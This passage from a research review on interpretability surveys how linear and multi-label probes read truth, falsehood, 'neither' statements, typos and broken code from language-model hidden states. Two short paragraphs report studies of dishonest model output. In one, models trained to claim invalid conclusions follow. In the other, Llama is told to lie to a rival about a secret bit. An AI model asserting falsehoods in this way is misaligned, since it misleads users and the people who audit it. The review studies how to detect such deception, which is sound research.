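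The examples are also mixed. Steering Llama towards inconceivable events after "Someone hit the ball with a" still produced the sensible continuations "bat" and "club". In Gemma, the same kind of steering produced "team" after openings about measuring furniture, feeding a child and fixing a car, so the vector may make certain words more likely regardless of the sentence. Some continuations were ill-formed, as when Llama continued "Someone treated the wound using a" with "The". A test of whether nonsense and bad grammar are separate would need to count such errors and compare them with the errors caused by steering equally strongly in another direction.

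### Contradictions and paradoxes

A square circle, unlike a drink chilled with fire, would be impossible even if the laws of nature were different. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied this kind of logical failure using Gemma 3 4B, a model trained to follow instructions, and 17 families of statements. Each family had a puzzling statement such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings of it, and a similar statement that made sense, such as "The previous sentence is false".

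Lee asked the model to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and probed the hidden state just before it answered. A probe for coherent versus other statements reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34 when tested on families it had not seen. Classifiers that used only the statements' wording or length did little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But every coherent statement was a control written to match a puzzling one, so the probe may have relied on some other difference between the controls and the rest. It may also have detected the answer the model was about to give, which a second probe predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.92.

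The model's own answers were poor. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Lee suggests that the model more readily represents that something is wrong than what is wrong. Plots of the hidden states also showed no separate clusters for the four labels, but this is weak evidence for a shared signal because the plots show only the two directions in which hidden states vary most. At one of the four layers plotted, nearly all of that variation was in the hidden state's length. Lee did not train a probe to tell contradictions from paradoxes, and such a probe would have had few examples to learn from, with only six families of contradictions and eight of paradoxes.

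## Truth probes given statements that are neither true nor false

A two-way truth probe has to label every sentence true or false, even a nonsensical or ill-formed one. Several studies have examined this problem using well-formed statements about made-up places, medicines and words.

### One truth direction, then two

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found truth directions without labelling any statements as true or false. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities of truth adding up to about 1. This assumes that one of the two answers is true, but a model may have learned nothing that favours either answer to a question about an invented city. Marks and Tegmark then showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that a difference-of-means direction fitted to labelled statements often works across topics.

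Negation complicated this picture. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues used two directions to explain why probes fitted to affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Let t_A be the direction from false to true among affirmative statements, and t_N the same among negated ones. Up to scale, the two directions are:

- general truth: t_G = ½(t_A + t_N)
- polarity: t_P = ½(t_A − t_N)

Moving along t_G leads towards truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while moving along t_P leads towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements therefore uses t_A = t_G + t_P, whereas the truth direction for negated statements is t_N = t_G − t_P. Since t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|², the probe will tend to rank negated statements backwards when t_P is longer than t_G.

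*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.415 between t_A and t_N in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954.

The balance between the two directions also changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and general truth only about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. General truth dominated in later layers, so the two directions may describe a stage of the computation more than a fixed feature of the model.

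### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The truth of these statements became readable at later layers than the truth of simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96. Wrong sums and wrong facts therefore seem to share a signal, even though detecting a wrong sum takes calculation rather than recall.

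This sharing broke down on harder tasks. In one task, each statement listed five cities and gave the number that were in a particular country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on these longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The hidden states contained information about whether the count was right, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. The hidden states of correct and incorrect equations also overlapped more as sums increased to two and then three steps.

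The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without such a question, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with one. A truth probe that fails on malformed text might therefore fail because of the layer, the prompt or the facts used to train it.

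### How much wording alone explains

A probe can also score well because a statement's wording reveals its label. The wording-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* were close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but they were 97–99% accurate on the two that compare numbers, because the wording of the numbers determines the label. A high probe score on those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

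Testing on a different dataset removes most of this advantage. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were 97% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses such a result as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieves:

(probe − wording) / (maximum − wording) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

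Truth probes therefore use information from hidden states that wording can't supply. The same check matters just as much for a probe that separates invented names from real ones, since spelling alone might be enough to tell them apart.

### A definition of "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that truth probes need a third label. They define the three labels by the support that a statement φ receives from the model's internal knowledge K, with two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

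- true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false: P(not-φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not-φ | K) < ξ

The definition depends on what the model has learned, so a statement that is true or false in the world can be "neither" for a particular model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training would have no support for the statement or its negation.

Researchers rarely know what a model has learned, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names to stand in for things the model hadn't learned. They split real names into overlapping groups of two or three letters, counted how often each group followed another, and sampled new names from those counts. They then searched databases and the web and discarded any names they found. They kept 219 of the 500 invented city names.

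| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About half the statements in each dataset are negated. The real cities, medicines and words come from published databases.

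### Where two-way probes place "neither" statements

A two-way probe needs a way to abstain before it can classify a statement as "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added conformal prediction, which compares a new statement's score with the scores of held-out statements whose labels are known. For each label, the method calculates roughly what share of the held-out statements fit their own labels no better than the new statement fits that label. It keeps a label if the share is above 10%. If exactly one label remains, the probe outputs that label. If both or none remain, the result counts as "neither".

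This addition can't fix a probe whose direction is wrong for the task. The probe still reduces each hidden state to one number, with false statements at one end and true ones at the other. A very high score always fits "true" and a very low one always fits "false", so only statements that score in between can come out as "neither", and nothing in the training makes invented statements score in that range.

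In Llama 3 8B, a difference-of-means probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but it labelled most "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. They fell in both the true and false regions instead of forming a separate group. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe labelled the malformed text "false" for the same reason: it did not use the number that set that text apart.

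Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score the three-way task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and around 0 for guessing. Across 16 models, the two-way difference-of-means probe scored 0.60–0.80 on cities, 0.48–0.60 on medicines and 0.36–0.42 on words. Given the mix of labels in each dataset, a classifier that labels every true and false statement correctly, but calls half of the "neither" statements true and half false, would score about 0.66, 0.77 and 0.51. The probe therefore did worse than this classifier on medicines and words.

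### How the three-way probe works

The probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement, because the last token may not carry the truth signal best. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take the hidden states of every token at one layer. Together they form a "bag", which has the label of the whole statement.
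2. To build the "true" probe, treat true statements as positive bags and all others as negative. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes, on the assumption that a positive bag contains at least one positive token and a negative bag contains none.
3. Score every token in the positive bags. Keep the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only if they lie in the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Relabel the rest as negative.
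4. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens with their new labels.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 for "false" and "neither", which gives three probes.
6. Rescale the three scores to z_true, z_false and z_neither, and convert them into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).
7. Apply conformal prediction, and abstain unless exactly one label remains.

If the rescaled scores were 2 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "neither", the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The last step is to subtract the highest probability among the other labels from a label's own probability, which gives 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73 for "true", and test whether that margin is normal for correctly labelled statements.

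### Scores by model

The next table gives sAwMIL's scores when it labels new statements using the last token's hidden state. Each cell lists the base model's score first, then the chat version's. The two biomedical models have only chat versions.

| Model | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
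| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-Med42 8B | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

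The hidden states therefore separate invented statements from both true and false ones, even though two-way probes do not detect the difference. Asking the models directly worked much less well. The best model, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 0.82 on cities, 0.52 on medicines and 0.35 on words, and most models gave one answer too often.

Most of the improvement over two-way probes seems to come from the third label rather than from sAwMIL's more elaborate training. A simpler three-way classifier, trained only on the last token, did about as well as sAwMIL at that token. The elaborate training helped more when the probe had to find the relevant token itself. In that setting, sAwMIL's scores hardly changed, while the difference-of-means probe's scores fell to between 0 and 0.31.

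Transfer between subjects was weaker and depended on the model. Probes trained on cities scored 0.38–0.78 on medicines and 0.47–0.81 on words. Probes trained on words transferred better to cities, scoring 0.78–0.96. The study's summary gives an average of 0.82 for probes trained on cities, which is higher than any of their individual transfer scores, so the average must have been calculated differently.

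### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis. If they did, the directions of the "true" and "false" probes should have a cosine similarity near −1, but it was well above that, especially for sAwMIL.

The way the probes are trained could produce this result on its own. The "true" probe separates true statements from false and "neither" statements together, and the "false" probe separates false statements from the other two classes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, true and false text differed only on the second number. If the malformed text there is treated as the "neither" class and all three classes are the same size, subtracting the mean of the other two classes from each class's mean gives a "true" direction of (1, 1) − (−0.5, −0.75) = (1.5, 1.75) and a "false" direction of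 (1, −1) − (−0.5, 0.25) = (1.5, −1.25). Their cosine similarity is about 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in the example.

The "true" direction does affect what the models write. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the hidden state just before the answer forwards or backwards along it, and measured the change in log probability for the correct ending (C) and for a random ending of the same length (R). The effect specific to the correct ending is:

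(C forwards − R forwards) − (C backwards − R backwards)

This effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL, compared with 24 for the difference-of-means probe. The experiments did not include steering along the "neither" direction, so it is unclear whether models use that signal.

### What the third label might be detecting

Every "neither" statement in these datasets contains two invented names, while the true and false statements contain real ones. A probe may therefore assign the third label only because the names are unfamiliar. Transfer from cities to medicines doesn't rule this out, because both sets have unfamiliar names. It is also unclear how much the spelling contributes, because none of the six methods that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared used wording alone. Sampling the invented names from real letter patterns weakens the spelling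 clue but doesn't remove it.

A stricter test would use familiar names in statements whose truth the model can't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts that postdate the model's training data. A probe that detects missing support should label these statements "neither", but one that detects only unfamiliar names would not.

Another way to vary familiarity is to use statements from fiction. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) collected statements from novels, television and other fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". They treat these as neither true nor false, even when they are true within the story, because they are not true of the real world. They compared them with two sets of invented statements, one imitating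 the letter patterns of real names and the other imitating those of fictional names.

To check that the sets differed in familiarity, they measured the probability that each model gave to the final name or word. On average, this probability was highest for true statements, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. This is a confound, because a signal that separates invented statements from the others could partly be a signal of low probability.

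### How far the boundary moved

In tests of 21 models, Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer recognised. If the original probe recognised 100 true statements and the retrained one missed 4 of them, the loss would be 4%.

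Fictional and invented statements both caused small losses, below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Invented statements often caused at least as much loss as fictional ones, especially for medicines and words, but the pattern was not consistent and the differences were tiny.

A small loss is weak evidence of where the "neither" statements lie. Suppose all the statements lay along a line, with the "neither" statements between the true and the false. Relabelling the "neither" statements would move the boundary from one side of that group to the other, but every true statement would stay on the correct side, so the loss would be zero. The loss would also be zero if the three kinds formed separate clusters at the corners of a triangle, since a straight line can divide any two corners from the third. We would expect a large loss if the false statements lay in the middle. A small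 loss is therefore evidence against that arrangement, but it can't be used to distinguish between the other two.

Prompting produced much larger changes. Dies and colleagues gave models 100 statements of one kind, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of true statements that models accepted before this prompting but not after it.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
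|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements disrupted the models' answers more than fictional ones did. But "false" and "neither" both count as a loss, so we can't tell from the figures whether models rejected the true statement or became unsure. A hundred lines about nonexistent towns might also lead a model to expect another nonexistent town. The prompt doesn't state that these lines are true, so the experiment tests the effect of surrounding text more than that of accepting new facts.

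In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) interpret sAwMIL's "true" label as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. For each believed statement P, they build sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the probe doesn't label false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences that a similar probe still scores as sufficiently true.

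Across 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs also changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them, even compared with beliefs the probe scored as similarly true. The stability score pools true and "neither" statements, so it doesn't measure how much the invented statements alone weaken a belief. Interpreting "neither" as suspended belief also assumes that the label reflects more than an unfamiliar name.

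### Malformed statements remain untested

In these studies, "neither" means that a statement is well-formed but has no known truth value. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is grammatical and would be true or false if both places existed. It resembles a statement with a failed presupposition, because it refers to a city that doesn't exist. It has little in common with "located Staakess the in is Marbate", which is ill-formed because its words are out of order.

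The word definitions come closer to ill-formed text, apparently by accident. One statement labelled false, "Decalogue is an astronomer", is arguably a category mistake, since the Decalogue is the Ten Commandments. Its label therefore fits the view that category mistakes are false. One labelled true, "Shouter is a type of a communicator", lacks the article that standard English requires before "Shouter". The probes can evidently learn to label sentences like these, but the same template produced true, false and "neither" statements, so the missing article doesn't help to tell them apart. The scores also don't separate category mistakes from ordinary falsehoods.

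Unfinished sentences also resemble ill-formed text, but they differ from it because they can still be completed as well-formed sentences. The difference-of-means probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested gave confident labels to tokens in "The city of Tokyo is in", before any country had appeared. The three-way probes left these tokens unlabeled, as they had been trained to do.

Even a probe with a third label might mislabel malformed text. It abstains based on the margin between its three probabilities, not on how far a hidden state is from the training data. A malformed sentence could therefore lie far from all three groups and still be labelled "false" by a wide margin. Testing this would require giving the probe ungrammatical strings and category mistakes, and counting separately how often each is labelled "true", "false" and "neither".

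## Truth probes given true and false statements in damaged wording

A typo usually doesn't change a statement's meaning. "Paris is the captial of France" is still true, and "Rome is the captial of France" is still false. If damaged wording didn't affect how a model represents truth, a truth probe would separate true from false statements as well with typos as without them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with several kinds of altered wording and found that probes usually separated the altered statements less well.

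### The alterations and the probes

Haller and colleagues used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All but one were instruction-tuned. The simplest of the four datasets, True-False, has plain statements on topics such as cities and animals. The other three have multiple-choice questions: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They joined each question to one of its candidate answers, so each pair was either correct or incorrect.

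Three methods measured separability, each scored by AUC. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, take the hidden state of the last token as input. The third, P(True), uses the model's output. It prompts the model with six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

The table shows an example of each alteration and its effect on the neural-network probe for True-False statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar the text is to the model.

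| Alteration | Illustration | Form | Perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (1–5 character edits) | Paris is the capitl of Frznce | Ill-formed | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Stray punctuation (every 5–25 characters) | Paris is t;he capital !of France | Ill-formed | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| "Yoda" word order | The capital of France, Paris is | Well-formed but unusual | Rises | Falls in proportion |
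| Translation into French or Spanish | Paris est la capitale de la France | Well-formed | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | Paris is not the capital of France | Well-formed | No change | No change |

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered version of the data. In most of the transfer tests described so far, a probe could fail because the signal had moved to a different direction. A retrained probe can learn the new direction, so a low AUC suggests that the statement's truth has become harder to read from that hidden state.

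Retraining also explains why negation did not hurt the probes. Probes trained only on affirmative statements rank negated ones in reverse, and training on negated statements avoids this. P(True), which involves no training, got worse on negated statements.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

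Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

To check that perplexity tracks unfamiliarity, Haller and colleagues counted how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in Dolma, the public training text of the first OLMo models. Across versions of the True-False dataset, higher counts went with lower perplexity (correlation −0.69). AUC also fell as statements became less familiar by this measure.

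Perplexity is less suitable for comparing languages. Models often split French words into more tokens than English ones, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity per token. A translated statement could therefore have the same perplexity as an English one but be less familiar to the model.

### How much separability the models lost

Before any alteration, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on True-False in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The neural-network probe's AUC on the four datasets ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Haller and colleagues plot the AUC after each alteration but do not list the values. They summarise the decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUC against perplexity. A more negative slope means that AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

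| Model | True-False, linear | True-False, neural network | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
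| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 |

Most slopes are negative, but their sizes are hard to interpret. The study describes them as standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a line relating two standardised variables, so they must be on some other scale. Perplexity is also measured with each model separately, so the same loss of AUC could give a flatter slope for a model whose perplexity rises much more on damaged text.

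The Gemma results don't fit the claim that truth representations degrade in every model. In Gemma 3 4B, none of the neural-network probe's slopes on the four datasets is larger than its standard error. The linear probe's slopes are all 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, but a probe stuck at chance would produce the same result, so those zeros aren't evidence of robustness either.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more brittle. Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest slopes for both probes on True-False, but its P(True) slope is shallower than the 8B model's. The larger model may still have the information needed to judge damaged statements, but in a form that a probe on one token at one layer doesn't detect.

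### Ill-formed text against unusual text

The drop in AUC doesn't seem to depend on whether the altered text is ill-formed. Yoda word order is grammatical, but it lowered AUC in line with its perplexity, just as typos and stray punctuation did. Translation produces ordinary sentences in another language, and it lowered AUC more than its perplexity would predict. Unfamiliarity better explains the effects of typos, punctuation and Yoda word order, but it doesn't explain the effect of translation.

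Some of the damage may also change the claim. Typos fall at random positions, and changing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is well-formed and false but still labeled true. Such cases are probably rare, but they would lower the AUC even if the model represented every statement's truth perfectly.

Other studies confirm that a truth-related direction can fail on well-formed rewording, but the size of the effect varies greatly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers, then tested them on new questions with openings such as "To be precise" added to the answers. The AUC was 0.926. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" was almost perfect on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, but its AUC on paraphrased questions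 was only 0.52–0.59. Replacing a few words did as much harm as restructuring the question or translating it into another language and back. Adding an opening is a much milder change than paraphrasing, and neither study retrained its probe on the new wording.

### Pushed towards "false", squeezed or unrecognised

A truth signal can fail on damaged text in several ways. The model could represent bad form as a sign of falsehood, which would push the scores of both true and false statements towards "false". Both sets of scores could instead move towards the middle. Or the model might not identify what the statement is about, and so have little basis for representing it as true or false.

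Suppose a probe's scores for undamaged statements average +2 for true ones and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold at 0. The table shows what the same probe would do if damage shifted both averages by the same amount or moved them closer together, with the standard deviation unchanged.

| Statements | Mean score, true | Mean score, false | AUC | True statements labelled false |
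|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | +2 | −2 | 0.998 | 2% |
| Pushed towards "false" | −1 | −5 | 0.998 | 84% |
| Squeezed towards the middle | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.76 | 31% |

The average scores that the original probe gives to damaged true and damaged false statements would distinguish these cases, but Haller and colleagues don't report them. Their retrained probes show that damage did more than shift the scores, because a shift alone would leave the AUC unchanged. But damage may also have pushed the scores towards "false", and this wouldn't show up in a retrained probe, which sets a new threshold.

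A probe's scores can shift while still separating true from false. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and some learned to claim that conclusions followed when they didn't. A probe fitted before this training still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.92–0.99, but at its old threshold it classified 55–98% of the invalid ones as valid.

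Testing the original probe alongside a retrained one would also show whether the signal had moved to a new direction in the hidden states. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how far the two probes' results can differ. Llama 3.1 8B was given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Under one version of the instructions, a probe retrained on the ally trials had an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit on the rival trials, while a probe trained under another version and reused unchanged had an AUC of 0.986. In the ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer were always the same, so the retrained probe could learn either. Haller and colleagues' probes don't have this problem, but the example shows why a retrained probe's score alone is not enough to describe what changed in the hidden states.

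In their study of how context affects truth directions, Adarsh and colleagues measure the angle by which the direction turns and the change in its length. The same measures would suit damaged text, where a large angle would suggest that the signal had moved and a shorter direction that it had been compressed.

### When translation turns the signal

Translation is the clearest case of a truth signal that moves. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The models' own verdicts averaged an AUC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, while a linear probe reached 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the others. For Arabic claims in Llama 3.2 3B, the model's verdicts were close to chance, with an AUC of 0.523, but a probe reached 0.871.

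They then shifted and rotated the hidden states for each language to line up with the English ones. Neither operation adds or removes information, so any improvement must come from information the hidden states already contained. The AUC of the Arabic verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average gap between English and the other languages shrank by 75%. About half of the original gap arose because the model encoded the truth more weakly in the other languages, and the rest because it made poorer use of what it had encoded.

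This is hard to reconcile with the sharp loss that Haller and colleagues found after translation, since their retrained probes could have followed a rotation of the truth direction. The results may differ because the studies probed different hidden states. Ahmad and colleagues asked for a verdict and read the hidden state just before the answer, whereas Haller and colleagues read the last token of the bare statement, at a layer chosen for the English originals. Poulis and colleagues found that putting a question before the statement changes the truth direction, which suggests that such differences matter.

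The choice of token and layer could also exaggerate the effect of typos. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a typo rotated the hidden state at the damaged token by 43–56°, and most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. The pattern held in three models, including the more recent Gemma 4 E4B. Many True-False statements are barely ten tokens long, so a typo will often still affect the last token.

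### Brittle knowledge or failed recognition

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models may learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations" tied to the wording of their training text. They suggest this could explain why small changes to a prompt can alter benchmark scores so much. As evidence, they report that separability fell about as fast on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as on the full set. Topics with more familiar wording weren't more robust either, so the researchers doubt that more training text would solve the problem.

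The model could instead know the fact but fail to connect it with the damaged words, as a person might know where a city is but not recognize its misspelt name. The MMLU check doesn't separate these explanations, because the model answered those questions in their original wording and might have failed on the damaged versions.

Several results fit the idea that models fail to recognize damaged words. In *Word Form Matters* (2025), the hidden states of words with scrambled letters moved closer to those of the original words from layer to layer, but recovery was less complete when the scrambling was worse. A probe layer chosen for clean text may therefore be too early for damaged text. Unusual form doesn't always prevent recognition, though. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that three models recovered many whole words in their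 hidden states when the input was split into single characters.

Recognition can also fail when nothing is misspelt. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often answered a question correctly when it used the name "The New York Times" but not when it used "NYT". Sometimes the less official name worked better. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge more than whether its answer is true. If truth probes rely partly on this recall signal, anything that makes a name harder to recognise would weaken them.

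Calderon and Yona (2026) report in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that the leading newer models have stored nearly all the facts they were tested on but can't recall many of them. This is evidence for failed access rather than missing knowledge, although the study examined factual errors in general, not damaged wording.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, cite the brittleness result as one of several signs that truth probes generalise poorly, and ask whether better training would help. They added "True" or "False" to models' own answers to trivia questions and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probes couldn't succeed from answer length or style alone. Small neural-network probes had an AUC of 0.68–0.74 on one new set of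 questions and 0.57–0.68 on another, which is evidence for a shared but modest signal of correctness. These results don't directly answer Haller and colleagues, whose probes lost accuracy even when trained on the same kind of text as the test.

A direct test would measure, for each damaged statement, whether the original words can still be recovered from the hidden states. If the truth signal fails only when the words can't be recovered, the problem is word recognition. Failures even when they can be recovered would make the case for brittle knowledge much stronger.

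### Distinct signals can still interfere

These results do not show that models represent bad form and falsehood in the same way. The two signals could be distinct, in that a model represents them along different directions, even if they are not independent and a change in one also changes the other.

The earlier two-dimensional example can be changed to show this. Suppose the first number tracks form and the second tracks truth, with these averages:

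- well-formed: (1, 1) for true statements and (1, −1) for false ones
- damaged: (−2, 0.25) for true statements and (−2, −0.25) for false ones

The direction from damaged to well-formed text is (3, 0), and the truth direction for well-formed text is (0, 2). These directions are perpendicular, and neither probe could do the other's task better than chance. A transfer test would correctly show two distinct signals. But damage also reduces the truth scores from ±2 to ±0.5. If their standard deviation stays at 1, the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.76, as in the squeezed case above.

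Haller and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against independence, at least in most of the models they tested. But they didn't train a probe to tell damaged statements from undamaged ones and compare its direction with the truth direction, so their results provide little evidence about whether the signals are distinct.

Damaged wording can also interfere with the truth signal more than strange meaning interferes with the grammar signal. Li and Kim's grammar probes lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on sentences that made no sense. The truth signal may be more fragile because the model first has to work out what the sentence claims, and damaged wording makes that harder.

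## Code that breaks the rules and code that gives the wrong result: probes, features and steering

Code makes it easier to tell ill-formed text from incorrect text. A parser or compiler can check whether a program follows the rules of its language, and tests can check whether it does its job. The border between the two still depends on the language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) points out that an undeclared variable stops a program from compiling in some languages but causes an error only at run time in others.

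### Probes for misspelled, jumbled and replaced code

In *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) trained linear probes to recognise damaged Java. They used eight code models with 84 to 223 million parameters, along with BERT, which was trained only on English prose. For each of six kinds of damage, they altered half of 10,000 methods (Java's name for functions), so guessing would score 50%. The probe received one hidden state that summarised the whole method.

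| Damage | Illustration | Best code model | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled type | `float` → `flaot` | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Comparison replaced by assignment | `<=` → `+=` | 83.5% | 65.3% |
| Neighbouring tokens swapped | `int foo = 4;` → `int = foo 4;` | 71.2% | 51.4% |
| Name replaced by another from the same method | `total` → `count` | 71.0% | 54.6% |
| Keyword replaced by a similar one | `double` → `int` | 65.0% | 61.5% |
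| Keyword replaced by a random one | `int` → `for` | 64.3% | 62.4% |

Misspelled types were by far the easiest to detect, but BERT did nearly as well on them as the code models, so detecting them took hardly any knowledge of Java. Swapped tokens are a better test of syntax. BERT was close to chance on them, and only two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, scored above 55%. CodeBERT's training included spotting replaced tokens, which may explain some of its success.

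The probes' accuracy depended on more than whether the damage broke the grammar. Replacing `int` with `for` nearly always breaks it, while replacing `double` with `int` can leave a program that compiles and returns a less precise number. The probes detected both about equally well. They did better on replaced names, even though the altered method can still compile if the new name has the right type. Karmakar and Robbes trained a separate probe for each kind of damage, so we can't tell from the scores whether different kinds share a signal.

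### A direction for correct code

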